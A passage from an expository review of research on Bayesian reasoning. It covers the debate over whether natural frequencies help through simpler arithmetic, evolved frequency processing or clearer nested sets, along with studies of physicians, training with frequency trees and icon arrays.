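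| Version of the problem | Computational claim | Evolutionary claim | Nested sets account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, worded so that the groups are clear | Little help, because the multiplications remain | Little help, because there are no counts | Helps |
| Whole-number "chances" for one person | Helps, because the arithmetic is as short as with counts | Little help, unless people read chances as counts | Helps |
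| Natural frequencies in confusing wording | Helps | Helps | Little help |

Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) write in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* that the nested sets account also predicts that people with stronger analytic abilities will do better, because finding and using the sets takes effort.

### Joint statements and rare events

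Lewis and Keren argued in 1999 that the Salzburg experiment had changed two things at once, replacing probabilities with frequencies and conditional statements with joint ones. A solver can take the 8 and the 95 directly from the counts, whereas the 80% and the 9.6% are conditional on having or not having cancer. Lewis and Keren thought a fair translation into frequencies would keep the conditional form, as in "800 of every 1,000 women with cancer". When they tested both kinds of frequency, 30% of participants solved the joint version and 4% solved the conditional one, according to *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* (Ayal and Beyth-Marom, 2014).

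Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that Lewis and Keren had confirmed the thesis they were disputing, because the conditional version used normalised frequencies, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had never expected to help. They added that their own experiment had already tested joint statements without counts, in the short menu of the probability format, and that participants had done better with the matching counts in all 15 problems.

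This shows that joint statements do not explain the whole gap between the formats. It does not show that the counts explain the rest, since the question also changed with the format and may account for part of it. The result of 30% against 4% does not distinguish between the two accounts either, because normalising the counts has two effects. It lengthens the calculation, and it breaks the nesting, since 800 women with cancer cannot be part of a sample in which only 10 have it.

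Also in 1999, Barbara Mellers and Peter McGraw agreed that natural frequencies help people picture nested sets. They proposed that the benefit shrinks when every event in the problem is common, with a probability above 5%. They compared the cab problem, where the base rate is 15%, to a problem where it is 1%. In the cab problem, people did almost as well with probabilities as with natural frequencies.

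Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reexamined their 15 problems, whose base rates ranged from 0.005% to 80%. Four contained only common events. The gap between the formats nearly disappeared in the cab problem, as Mellers and McGraw had found, but not in the other three. Although three problems are a small sample, they show that common events do not always remove the benefit of natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage could not explain why the cab problem was different.

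The exchange also concerned the size of the effect. Mellers and McGraw's students solved problems less than half as often as the Salzburg students did. Mellers and McGraw suspected that practice explained the difference, since each of their students saw one problem and each Salzburg student worked on 30 tasks. But the Salzburg students had done slightly better on their first task than on the other 29, so Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought a difference in mathematical schooling was more likely. If they are right, the 46% solution rate from Salzburg is more typical of students with good school mathematics than of students in general.

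### Parts of a whole

In 2000, Laura Macchi made the stronger claim that the benefit comes from partitive wording rather than from counts. Partitive wording names a whole group and then states what part of it has some property, as in "80% of the people who are ill test positive" rather than "If a person is ill, the probability of a positive test is 80%". When Macchi put normalised figures into partitive wording, people did as well with them as with natural frequencies.

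Macchi's result is hard to reconcile with Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's Study 2, where the wording "80% of women with breast cancer" helped no more than a probability did. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, suggest that the difference may come from how Macchi gave the base rate. She gave it as a count, such as "10 out of 100", which may have led people to turn the other figures into counts too. They also note that her groups were small.

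A larger test gave 510 adults in the United Kingdom a problem about prenatal screening for Down syndrome. With clear wording, 22.7% solved it in natural frequencies, but only 4.3% solved it in percentages. With the usual wording, 4.0% solved it in natural frequencies. Natural frequencies were of little use without clear wording, and clear wording barely helped people solve the percentage version. The low figure for percentages goes against the strong form of the nested sets account, which holds that clear groups are enough. It fits the computational claim, since a solver with percentages still has to multiply. The low figure for natural frequencies with the usual wording is equally a problem for the view that they work by themselves.

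Jonathan Evans and colleagues complained in 2000 that nobody had compared frequency and probability problems that were alike in all other respects. They thought that the frequency problems in earlier experiments had "cued a mental model of set inclusion". According to Ayal and Beyth-Marom, frequencies beat probabilities in the experiments by Evans and colleagues, and in those that Sloman and colleagues published in 2003, only when the presentation helped people to see one set inside another. Hoffrage, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2002), in *Representation facilitates reasoning*, repeated the earlier reply that such critics had confused natural frequencies with frequencies in general. That reply answers anyone who tests normalised frequencies and finds no benefit, but it does not explain why natural frequencies also fail when the wording is poor.

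### A problem stated in chances

Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez used numbers of chances to keep the structure of natural frequencies without using any frequencies. In this format, the Disease X problem would read: "A person has 10 chances in 100 of being ill. Of these 10 chances, 8 are associated with a positive test. Of the other 90 chances, 9 are associated with a positive test. Out of 100 chances, how many does the person have of testing positive, and how many of those are chances of being ill?"

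The answer is again 8 out of 17, and the steps are the same as with counts of people, but the text is about one person and its numbers don't come from counting.

Girotto and Gonzalez (2001), in *Solving probabilistic and statistical problems*, predicted that people with no training would solve such problems if they could picture the subsets, whether of chances or of people, and if the question directed them to the right ones. Both parts of the prediction held, and people benefited from chances much as they did from frequencies. The question above also directs people to the right subsets, first the 17 and then the 8. Part of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from the question, as it had in Cosmides and Tooby's.

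Hoffrage and colleagues objected that chances are natural frequencies disguised as probabilities and lack the properties of real probabilities. The arithmetic supports this objection. The probability that an ill person tests positive is .80, which can be written as 8 in 10 or 80 in 100 without changing the problem. But in the chances version, "8 of these 10 chances" cannot become "80 of 100", because the solver would then add 80 to 9 instead of 8. The calculation stays the same if "people" replaces "chances" throughout.

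Girotto and Gonzalez (2002), in *Chances and frequencies in probabilistic reasoning*, maintained that people without training can solve problems about probabilities as well as about frequencies. People's success with chances supports the computational claim, because chances have the same arithmetic as natural frequencies. But it is a problem for the separate claim that the mind needs counts of events, because chances do not describe events that anyone has observed. Calling chances "natural frequencies" protects the ecological account only by redefining the term to mean a structure of numbers, which is already the nested sets account's explanation.

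The evolutionary claim can still hold if people turn chances into counts as they read. Gary Brase tested this in 2008 by finding out how participants had interpreted the chances. Those who interpreted them as frequencies reasoned better than those who interpreted them as probabilities, and clearly stated natural frequencies produced better results than chances did. This pattern held across several populations and ways of presenting the information. However, Brase could not assign people to an interpretation, so the frequency interpretation may not have caused the better reasoning. People who are good at such problems may be more inclined to imagine a population and therefore read chances as frequencies.

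### The exchange of 2007

Barbey and Sloman reviewed the dispute in an article published with replies from other researchers. They sorted the explanations into five, ranging from a sealed-off module to nested sets with two reasoning systems, and listed the conditions each one requires for people to stop neglecting base rates. The only condition common to all five is that people can see how the sets nest, and Barbey and Sloman concluded that the others were unnecessary. They also predicted that people would do better with more time, stronger incentives or external aids, because using the rule-based system takes effort.

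Gigerenzer and Hoffrage answered that their 1995 article already contained both the relations between sets and the simpler computation, and that their critics had therefore presented part of the original theory as a rival to it. Much of this is fair, since the 1995 predictions follow from the structure of the counts. But Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also claimed in that article that the mind is tuned to frequencies, and the nested sets account does not rely on this claim.

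Other commentators accepted the nested-sets explanation but doubted the two-system theory. Newell and Hayes (2007) found the evidence for nested sets persuasive but thought Barbey and Sloman had not specified the two-system theory well enough. Keren, van Rooij and Schul (2007) agreed that ecological rationality has weak support, but pointed out that rejecting it does not establish that there are two systems. In their response, Barbey and Sloman acknowledged that there was much less agreement about the two systems than about the value of making sets clear.

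The errors from the 1995 studies give a further reason for doubt. Students who made the most common mistake, joint occurrence, were calculating, since with the standard menu they had to multiply two figures to get that answer. An associative system might well produce the answer "80%", though, because it just repeats the hit rate.

### Mental steps and matching questions

Ayal and Beyth-Marom proposed a simpler explanation, that success depends on how many steps a problem requires and whether the question matches the data. In their first study, 234 students in Israel read about 1,000 women who had a mammogram. Ten of the women had cancer. Eight of those ten tested positive, as did 92 of the other 990. The researchers varied which of these numbers each student saw.

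The easiest version gave the number of women who tested positive, 100, and the number of those who did not have cancer, 92, so the student only had to subtract 92 from 100. The two-step version was the ordinary natural-frequency problem, in which the student had to add two numbers before making the final comparison. The hardest version gave only the numbers of women who tested negative, 2 of the 10 with cancer and 898 of the 990 without. The student had to calculate 10 − 2 = 8 and 990 − 898 = 92, add 8 and 92 to get 100, and then relate the 8 to the 100.

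When students had to give a number of women, 55.2% answered the one-step version correctly, 20.7% the two-step, 23.3% the three-step and 10% the four-step. When they had to give a probability, the share fell from 32.3% with one step to 13.8% with four. All the students read natural frequencies, and the sets were nested even in the four-step version, so neither the format nor the nested sets can explain the decline unless the number of steps is also considered.

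Ayal and Beyth-Marom also concluded that the frequency format helps only with one-step problems. In their first study, asking for a number of women instead of a probability helped only with the one-step version. But nobody in that study read probabilities, so it cannot show that the advantage of the frequency format is limited in this way.

In a later study, they varied both the text and the question. The 166 students read about a device that flags dishonest insurance claims. The text said either that 150 of the 200 people it flagged had filed valid claims or that 75% of them had. The correct answer was 50 out of 200, or 25%.

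| | Question asks for a number of people | Question asks for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Text gives counts | 36.6% correct | 19.5% correct |
| Text gives probabilities | 9.5% correct | 33.3% correct |

Students did better when the text and question matched, and they answered faster, averaging 71 seconds rather than 95. Counts had no reliable advantage of their own, which is evidence against the evolutionary claim, though the groups had only about 41 students each. The result does not weaken the computational claim, because the text nearly stated the answer. Students did not have to combine a base rate with a hit rate, so there was no calculation for natural frequencies to shorten.

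The bottom row of the table conflicts with Cosmides and Tooby's finding that students who read a percentage did better when the question asked about a number of people. The results probably differ because such a question encouraged students in the Casscells problem to imagine a population and count instead of doing a harder calculation, whereas in the insurance problem it didn't help students who had already reached 25% and made them convert their answer.

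In a final study of 92 students, counts led to more errors when the group size changed, because the count then had to be rescaled. The text described 100 women with positive tests, 8 of whom had cancer. Among students asked for a count, 60.9% answered correctly for a new group of 100, but only 35% did for a group of 25, where the answer is 2. Students asked for a probability did about as well with either group (50% and 55.6%), because 8% is correct for both.

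### Numeracy, reflection and memory

If a mental module handled natural frequencies by itself, general ability should matter less when people receive information in that format. Fenwick and colleagues report that Chapman and Liu tested 342 students and found that those with higher numeracy, or skill with numbers, were much more accurate in both formats. Ayal and Beyth-Marom found the same among 130 business students who read probabilities: 70% of those with high scores on an eight-question numeracy test were correct, against 48% of the others. A mismatch between text and question lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points among the less numerate students and 13 among the more numerate, although this difference did not reappear in the insurance study. Researchers disagree on whether numerate people gain more or less from natural frequencies.

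Cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a tempting first answer before accepting it, also predicts success. Sirota and colleagues found in 2014 that it helped people pick the right group for the denominator. Elise Lesage and colleagues had reported in 2013 that both reflection and working memory predict accuracy even with natural frequencies. In the experiments reported in *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning* (2020), people with a larger working memory did better with natural frequencies, and people who had to hold a lot in mind at the same time did worse.

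Supporters of the nested-sets account read these correlations as evidence that people have to find the sets by ordinary, effortful thinking. Brase thinks numeracy and spatial ability instead show how well a person can turn a written problem into a form that suits the mind, which for him means frequencies. Since both accounts can explain the correlations, the results do little to decide between them. They weaken the idea of a module that runs without effort but don't rule it out, because people would still need memory to read the problem and do the sums before or after the module ran.

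### Training with chances, and the cost of poor wording

In 2015, Sirota and two colleagues tested the accounts by training one group with frequencies and another with chances, giving both groups visual aids. If people learn by converting probabilities into the format the mind handles best, training in frequencies should work better. If they learn how the sets fit together, the two kinds of training should work equally well.

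The share of correct answers was 64% to 74% after training and about 55% a week later. The two groups did not differ reliably. The Bayes factor was 5, so the results were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. This moderate evidence supports Sirota and colleagues' conclusion that people had learned a structure they could apply to new problems. But anyone who regards chances as natural frequencies under another name will say that both groups received the same training. Both groups also saw pictures, which may explain much of what they learned.

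Sirota and colleagues examined the wording itself in seven 2024 experiments with 4,909 adults in all. In the standard version of the Down syndrome problem, taken from earlier research, 15 of every 10,000 pregnant women carry a child with the condition. Solvers then read that a positive result is not certain and that "12 of every 15 such women" will have one. A similar sentence tells them that 799 of the 9,985 other women will also test positive. The improved version names each group instead of writing "such women", drops the conditional sentences, and introduces the 799 with "In addition to those 12 women". Its question also lists the two groups in the order the solver must fill them in. The answer to both versions is 12 out of 811, or 1.5%.

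In one experiment, 1.5% of participants solved the standard version and 27.6% the improved one. In another, researchers tested the changes separately. The success rate was 1.9% with the standard version, 6.0% with only the new question, 11.2% with only the new description, and 21.1% with both. Afterwards, all participants received the calculation itself, "12 out of (12 + 799)", and 86.7% got it right, although only 10% had solved the word problem. Most of them could therefore do the arithmetic but had not worked out from the text which calculation to do. Some of the improvement is probably due to the phrase "In addition to", which strongly hints at addition.

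Natural frequencies had no advantage on a similar problem about diabetes with the standard wording. In natural frequencies, 1.0% of participants solved it, against 3.4% in probabilities. Strict scoring does not explain the low success rates, because 70 of the 82 wrong answers close to the right one just repeated the base rate. Improved wording raised success with natural frequencies to 11.2%, but the researchers did not reword the probability version, so the difference between 11.2% and 3.4% reflects wording as well as format.

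Other changes to the text helped less than clear sentences did. Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum had found that mentioning a cause for the false positives, such as harmless cysts that show up on a mammogram, raised the success rate from 16% to 42%. When Sirota and colleagues added such a cause to the diabetes problem, 3.5% of participants solved it, compared with 1.9% without it.

### Where the accounts meet, and a proposal to study success

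After these exchanges, the two camps agree on most of what a good format does. It keeps the base rate in the numbers, shortens the calculation, and shows which group belongs in the denominator. A 2015 review, *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, reports that many critics preferred to speak of a "structural advantage" of natural frequencies instead of a "frequency advantage". The shorter calculation that natural frequencies allow depends on their nested structure, so an experiment that compares them with ordinary probabilities changes both at once.

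The evolutionary claim remains in dispute. Brase and Hill think the evidence favours it on balance, partly because it fits research on animal foraging and child development. They also argue that the ecological account predicted the benefits of natural frequencies and of certain pictures, while its rivals explained them only afterwards. A successful prediction is weaker evidence when it follows from the arithmetic alone, as the 1995 predictions do. Sirota and colleagues found no benefit from making the icons in a picture more lifelike.

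Fenwick and colleagues think the dispute has kept researchers focused on people's failures. A few people solve problems in the probability format without help, and neither account explains how they do it. In their 2026 article, Fenwick and colleagues borrow Gigerenzer's idea of an adaptive toolbox, a collection of simple methods from which a person picks one to suit the task. They suggest that the toolbox for Bayesian problems may include formulas, representations such as trees and tables, ways of relating sets, causal models, and habits of careful reading. On this view, natural frequencies and clear sets make some methods easier for beginners to use, but people can learn others.

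There is already some evidence that people use a variety of methods. Jan Woike and colleagues compared more than 10,000 answers to probability problems with Bayes' rule and five incorrect rules, which together accounted for about 64% of the answers. But we can't tell from a correct answer how a person reached it. The Salzburg student who cut up a beam and the Stanford students who imagined a population and counted the people in it would all have been classed as users of Bayes' rule.

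Fenwick and colleagues therefore want to compare experts in mathematics and statistics with beginners, following their reasoning by having them think aloud or tracking their eye movements. This could also test the older accounts. If experts silently turn percentages into counts, natural frequencies would seem to be more than an aid for beginners. If they work with odds or multiply the probabilities directly, practice can make a supposedly unnatural format usable. So far the article proposes research and reports few results. Its evidence that experts do well with probabilities includes the researchers' own unpublished work, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet specified how people choose between methods.

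## 1998 onward: physicians, and teaching people to translate probabilities into counts

Physicians interpret diagnostic tests for a living, so studying them can help show whether experience makes up for an awkward format. In 1998 Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer published a study of practising physicians, which they describe in more detail in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (2004). An interviewer visited 51 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf, mostly at their workplaces. Three gave no numerical answers, including a university professor who called statistical information "one big lie". The other 48 had practised for an average of 14 years and ranged from beginners to directors of clinics.

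### Forty-eight physicians and four tests

Each physician worked on four problems, judging how likely a disease was after a positive result on a routine test. The problems concerned bowel cancer and the haemoccult test, which detects blood in the stool; breast cancer and mammography; phenylketonuria, an inherited metabolic disorder, and the Guthrie test for newborns; and ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, and a blood test for the antigen HLA-B27. Every physician read two problems in probabilities and two in natural frequencies, so 24 physicians read each version of each problem.

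The physicians gave Bayesian answers 10% of the time with probabilities and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. The gain was smallest for phenylketonuria, where the share of Bayesian answers doubled, and largest for the two cancers, where it rose more than fivefold. On the mammography problem, the share rose from 8% to 46%, according to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage. The physicians spent 25% more time on the probability versions.

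In the bowel-cancer problem, the probability of having the cancer is 0.3%. A person with the cancer tests positive with a probability of 50%, and a person without it with a probability of 3%. Bayes' rule gives

(.003 × .50) / (.003 × .50 + .997 × .03) = .0015 / .03141 = .048

or about 5%. The 24 physicians who read the problem in this form gave answers from 1% to 99%. A patient with a positive test could have heard almost anything, depending on which of them was on duty.

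Hoffrage and Gigerenzer describe a typical participant, a 59-year-old clinic director they call "Dr. Average", who worked on problems in both formats. On the mammography problem, given in probabilities, he added the 80% hit rate to the 10% false-alarm rate, got 90%, and told the interviewer that she should test his daughter, who was studying medicine. The bowel-cancer problem was given in natural frequencies: 30 of every 10,000 people have bowel cancer, 15 of these 30 test positive, and so do 300 of the other 9,970. He said "But that's so easy" and answered 15 out of 315.

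The two formats led to different mistakes. With probabilities, 38 of the 96 answers were either the hit rate or the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. These two methods would also explain the answers of Eddy's physicians. With natural frequencies, only 10 answers were of this kind, but 15 repeated the base rate and 9 gave the share of all people who test positive. For a rare disease these answers are low, like the correct one, so non-Bayesian answers were off by an average of 29 percentage points with natural frequencies and 51 with probabilities. But a small error can still hide a serious misunderstanding. A physician who answers 0.3%, the base rate, in the bowel-cancer problem is less than five points off but has concluded that a positive test does not change the probability of disease.

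As in the Salzburg experiment, the question changed with the format, so some of the 36-point gain may come from a clearer question.

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave the same problems to 87 advanced medical students and 9 first-year interns, and also used the short menu, which gives only the joint figure and the total. With the standard menu, the share of Bayesian answers rose from 18% with probabilities to 57% with counts. With the short menu, it rose from 50% to 68%. These students did almost as well with the short menu's two probabilities as with the standard menu's three counts, whereas the Salzburg students had reached only 28% with the same two probabilities. People this comfortable with numbers seem to struggle mostly with combining the base rate with the other two rates, as the computational explanation of natural frequencies would predict.

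Having heard of Bayes' rule made little difference. About 40% of the medical students had heard of it, but with standard probabilities they gave Bayesian answers 19% of the time, compared with 17% for the other students. Some wrote that Bayes' rule would solve the problem but that they had forgotten it.

### Physicians in 2026

Physicians still find such problems hard when the figures are percentages. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight of these problems to 30 physicians from two hospitals and 56 students of psychology or medicine. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of all participants answered wrongly. Only two of the 30 physicians solved the hardest problem, which was about a laboratory test for the coronavirus.

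To distinguish wrong beliefs from guesses, Hefter and colleagues asked participants to rate their certainty from 0 to 4 after each problem. The rating was added to the score for a correct answer and subtracted for a wrong one, so the average could range from –4 to 4. Physicians averaged –0.55 and students –0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the physicians, specialists and senior doctors averaged –0.15, and junior doctors still in training averaged –1.24.

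Hefter and colleagues read the negative averages as a sign of misconceptions, though they concede that a negative average does not require high confidence. Someone who gets all eight problems wrong and rates their confidence in every answer as 1 scores –1, which is lower than the average physician's score but hardly shows a firm false belief. The senior doctors' advantage is also uncertain, because it comes from comparing 19 people with 11. In the 1998 study, younger physicians did better, with 35% Bayesian answers up to the age of 40 and 21% above it. Neither sample is large enough to settle whether experience helps.

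The researchers suggest that teachers first state the common mistake of thinking that a positive result on a sensitive test almost proves disease, then refute it and work through an example. They have not tested this approach on diagnostic problems.

### Why a better format is not always available

An experimenter can give physicians the counts, but test manuals and journal articles usually give percentages, which someone then has to convert into counts.

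HIV counselling shows the errors that can occur when nobody translates probabilities into counts. In another 1998 study, one of Gigerenzer's team visited 20 public health centres in Germany as a low-risk client, took an HIV test at each, and asked the counsellors what a positive result would mean. None of them used natural frequencies. Fifteen of the 20 said that a positive result would make infection 99.9% or 100% certain. One counsellor estimated that about 0.1% of men in the client's group were infected, and said that the test gives the right result for 99.9% of both infected and uninfected people. From these figures he concluded that a client who tests positive has a 99.9% chance of being infected.

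The counsellor's own numbers give a different answer. Of 1,000 such men, one is infected and almost certainly tests positive. One of the 999 others also tests positive. So a man who tests positive has about a 50% chance of being infected. The counsellor had all the information he needed to work this out, but in a form he did not know how to use.

### The translation, step by step

Training in natural frequencies teaches people to make this conversion themselves. Teachers often have them draw it as a tree, with the whole sample at the top, the ill and the healthy on the next level, and the test results for each group below. For the bowel-cancer problem the steps are:

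1. Choose a sample size, here 10,000 people.
2. Split the sample by the base rate. As 0.3% have bowel cancer, 30 people are ill and 9,970 are not.
3. Split each group by its own test rate. Half of the 30 ill people test positive, which makes 15. Of the 9,970 healthy people, 3% test positive, which makes about 299.
4. Read off the two counts of positive tests and compare the ill ones with all of them: 15 out of 15 + 299, or 4.8%.

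Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's version of the problem rounds the 299 to 300, which barely changes the result.

If the sample chosen in the first step is too small for a rare disease, the tree will contain fractions of people, and a solver who rounds them can get a badly wrong answer.

| Sample size | Ill | Ill and positive | Healthy and positive | Answer after rounding the positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
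| 100 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2.99 | 0 out of 3, or 0% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.5 | 29.91 | 2 out of 32, or 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 15 | 299.1 | 15 out of 314, or 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 150 | 2,991 | 150 out of 3,141, or 4.8% |

The method still works with fractions. Someone who keeps 1.5 and 29.91 still gets 4.8%, but has to reason about one and a half patients, which removes part of the appeal of counts. Rounding matters most for the smallest count used in the answer, usually the number of ill people who test positive. Multiplying the base rate by the hit rate gives .0015, or 15 in 10,000, so a starting group of 10,000 works well. Rounding 299.1 to 299 barely changes the answer because the count is large, whereas rounding 1.5 to 2 increases the number of detected cancers by a third.

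Translating probabilities into counts takes one more multiplication than the formula does, because the solver multiplies 10,000 by .003, 30 by .50 and 9,970 by .03. In the experiments with ready-made counts, the researcher had done this work in advance. If training in translation still helps people solve problems stated in probabilities, a shorter calculation cannot be the reason. One possible reason is that whole numbers are easier to handle than decimals. Another is that each number in the tree belongs to a group that the solver can name. The second explanation fits the nested sets account and Sirota and colleagues' finding that training with chances worked as well as training with frequencies.

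### Frequency training against rule training

In *Teaching Bayesian reasoning in less than two hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared a computer tutorial that taught people to put probabilities into Bayes' formula with one that taught them to translate probabilities into natural frequencies using trees and grids. According to Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, the frequency tutorial had about twice the immediate effect of the rule tutorial. Five weeks later the difference had grown. The median participant in the frequency group still solved 90% of the problems, while the median in the rule group had fallen to 15%.

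This is the strongest result in favour of teaching translation. A plausible explanation is that people who remember that the tree starts with a group of people can rebuild the rest, while a forgotten term in a formula is hard to work out. But Fenwick and colleagues point to a paid group in the same research that had learned the rule and later still solved about 70% of the problems. If payment made the difference, the drop to 15% partly reflects how hard people were willing to try, and the formula is easier to retain than that figure suggests.

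In 2002, Stephanie Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage made the comparison in a classroom, using a blackboard and an overhead projector instead of a computer. They taught medical students with examples from human genetics, and two months later gave them a problem stated in probabilities. It was solved by 47% of the students who had learned to draw frequency trees and 16% of those who had learned Bayes' formula. Both groups did better than they had before the course.

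The ratio of nearly three to one is impressive, but more than half of the students who had learned the better method still failed after two months. The groups may also have differed in how much they practised. A 2023 review, *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, describes the tree group as learning by doing, with several practice problems, and the other group as learning the rule and how to apply it. If the rule group practised less, that may explain some of its disadvantage.

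### A trial that found little difference

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to make the two lessons as similar as possible in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students' estimation*. They randomly assigned 231 students at two South Korean medical schools to one of two 15-minute videos. One showed how to build a frequency tree and the other how to use the formula. All test problems used probabilities and had four answer choices.

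| | Tree video | Formula video |
|---|---|---|
| Before the video | 68.7% correct | 69.4% correct |
| Right after it | 87.1% | 86.0% |
| One month later | 72.4% | 68.1% |
| Non-medical problems, one month later | 75.5% | 71.4% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically reliable. After a month, neither group was reliably better than before the video.

Kim and colleagues give two reasons for not replicating the German results. South Korean medical schools are extremely selective, and these students were already good at the task. The formula video also used a table of counts to explain where each term comes from, as is usual in South Korea, so both groups had seen the problem in frequencies. The second reason matters more for the argument about formats, because students may remember a formula longer if they understand it through counts than if they only memorise it. If so,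 the earlier trials compared trees with an unusually bare way of teaching the formula.

The multiple-choice format probably also raised everyone's scores. A guess had a one-in-four chance of being right, and the wrong options did not include the joint occurrence, the most common mistake in Salzburg. A student who would have written "0.9%" for the mammogram problem had a reason to reconsider because that answer was not listed.

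The tree video did work better than the formula video among students who had never taken a class on test accuracy. A month later, those who had watched the tree video got 74.9% of the problems right, against 58.7% for those who had watched the formula video. On the non-medical problems, the figures were 82.9% and 66.1%. Kim and colleagues conclude that medical schools should teach trees early, before students learn the formula. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is modest. The comparison covers fewer than 94 students, and both groups started at 69%, so the gap comes more from a drop in the formula group than from a rise in the tree group. Students who had taken such a class did about equally well with either video. Only 28% of those who watched the tree video drew trees afterward, compared with 50% of the students who had not taken a class, perhaps because they already had a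 method that worked.

*Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021) reports that medical students solved problems faster and more accurately with frequency trees. It also reports that probabilities were still the standard way of teaching Bayesian reasoning at the researchers' own medical school.

A larger study of 515 law and medical students compared four courses with no course. Three taught natural frequencies, two of them with a diagram, and the fourth taught the probability tree familiar from school. All four courses helped, but students who were already stronger in mathematics gained more. Such training may therefore widen the gap between people who are good with numbers and people who are not, while helping both.

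### Training and format together

Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, asked whether people who can translate probabilities into counts still benefit from being given the counts. They gave 577 final-year medical students in Germany a one-hour course. After ten minutes of explanation, the students spent half an hour in groups of four filling in trees for real medical tests, and then discussed the results. They answered the same two non-medical questions immediately before and after the course.

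The first question used percentages. In a forest, 20% of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom has a 20% probability of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5% probability. How likely is a poisonous mushroom to be red? Out of 100 mushrooms, 20 are red, and 4 of these are poisonous. Of the other 80, 4 are poisonous. So 4 of the 8 poisonous mushrooms are red, or 50%.

The second question used counts. Of 1,000 people in a town, 500 sing in a choir, and 100 of these singers are men. Of the other 500 people, 300 are men. The chance that a randomly chosen man sings in the choir is 100 out of 400, or 25%.

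| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms (percentages) | 36% correct | 64% correct |
| Choir (counts) | 68% correct | 89% correct |

Feufel and colleagues had expected trained students with percentages to outperform untrained students with counts, but the two groups' success rates, 64% and 68%, were too close to tell apart. An hour of teaching raised success with percentages to roughly the level that untrained students reached with counts. The course also gave students a method for the next set of percentages they met, at least for the few minutes between the lesson and the test, which changing the format could not do. Students must have learned something besides conversion, because success rose by 21 points on the choir question, which had nothing to convert. They had probably become better at choosing the counts that belong in the answer.

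The comparison between the formats is weaker than the comparison over time, because each format came with a different question. The choir question is also unusually easy. Its two groups are the same size, so a student who ignores the base rate and just compares 20% with 60% still gets the right answer. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the student understands why natural frequencies differ from normalised ones.

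The study had no control group, and the students saw the same questions twice. Feufel and colleagues think it implausible that seeing two questions once could produce gains of 20 to 30 points. They may be right, but longer practice can produce gains that large without any teaching.

### How much is practice?

Pighin and colleagues tested the effect of practice on 256 adults in a 2026 experiment. The participants solved four problems on the first day and six new ones on the second. Immediately afterwards they repeated the original four, and they did so again 8 to 10 days later. One group just read the problems. Another saw the important words and numbers in colour and bold, and learned after each practice problem whether their answer was right. A third group got the same feedback with a 32-second animation, in which figures of people separated into the ill and the healthy, and then into those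 who tested positive and those who tested negative.

About half the participants judged what a positive test means. The others judged the negative predictive value, the share of people with a negative test who are healthy. In the Disease X problem with 10 ill people among 100, this share is 81 out of 83.

| Question and kind of practice | First day | Right after practice | 8–10 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
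| Positive test, plain text | 34.9% | 59.9% | 58.5% |
| Positive test, highlighting and feedback | 38.6% | 65.7% | 64.3% |
| Positive test, animation and feedback | 48.8% | 70.8% | 65.5% |
| Negative test, plain text | 43.1% | 73.6% | 67.4% |
| Negative test, highlighting and feedback | 31.5% | 64.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative test, animation and feedback | 39.8% | 54.0% | 54.0% |

The people who read plain text improved by 25 to 30 points, even though they were not told whether their answers were right. Neither highlighting nor animation added a consistent benefit. For negative tests, the group with the animation improved least. At the end, the participants answered the kind of question they had not practised, and between 54% and 65% of their answers were correct, so they had learned more than one fixed response. But those problems reused the numbers from the first day, so some of the gain may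 come from familiarity with them.

In the 1995 Konstanz study, 36 tasks in percentages barely raised the share of Bayesian answers. Pighin and colleagues used natural frequencies throughout, which may be why their participants could improve on their own. Someone who rereads a problem in counts has a fair chance of noticing that the question is about the 17 people with positive tests. Someone who rereads "80%" and "10%" has no such hint, because they would have to calculate the 17 first.

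Pighin and colleagues taught no solution steps, so their result isn't evidence against teaching translation. But it does make trials without a practice-only group harder to interpret, including the one with the mushrooms and the choir. In 2019, however, Jeffrey Starns and colleagues tested a video that represented probabilities as the lengths of bars. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that people solved problems better after watching it, and that practice alone could not explain the improvement. They had learned to compare lengths, much like the Salzburg student who solved the German measles problem by cutting up a beam.

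## 2009 onward: icon arrays and other pictures for adults

Starns and colleagues used bars to teach people a method. In most experiments with pictures, people get no lesson. They are given a problem with a picture beside the text or in place of it, and have to work out for themselves how to use the picture.

### Building an icon array

Designers can mark the four groups of an icon array in different ways. *The effect of iconicity of visual displays on statistical reasoning* (Sirota, Kostovičová and Juanchich, 2013) used an array in which dark figures had an infection and figures inside a light-grey circle tested positive. *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (Bancilhon, Wright and colleagues, 2023) used the colour of the background to show disease and the colour of the figure to show the test result. Both designs give the test result its own mark, so in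 the Disease X problem, where 10 of 100 people are ill, the solver can find all 17 positives by looking for that mark.

The order of the groups matters too. Suppose a designer fills the grid with the 8 ill people who test positive, then the 2 ill people who test negative, then the 9 healthy people who test positive, and finally the other 81. The 2 ill people who test negative then split the 17 people who test positive into two blocks. Putting those 2 first keeps all 17 together, and the 10 ill people still form one block.

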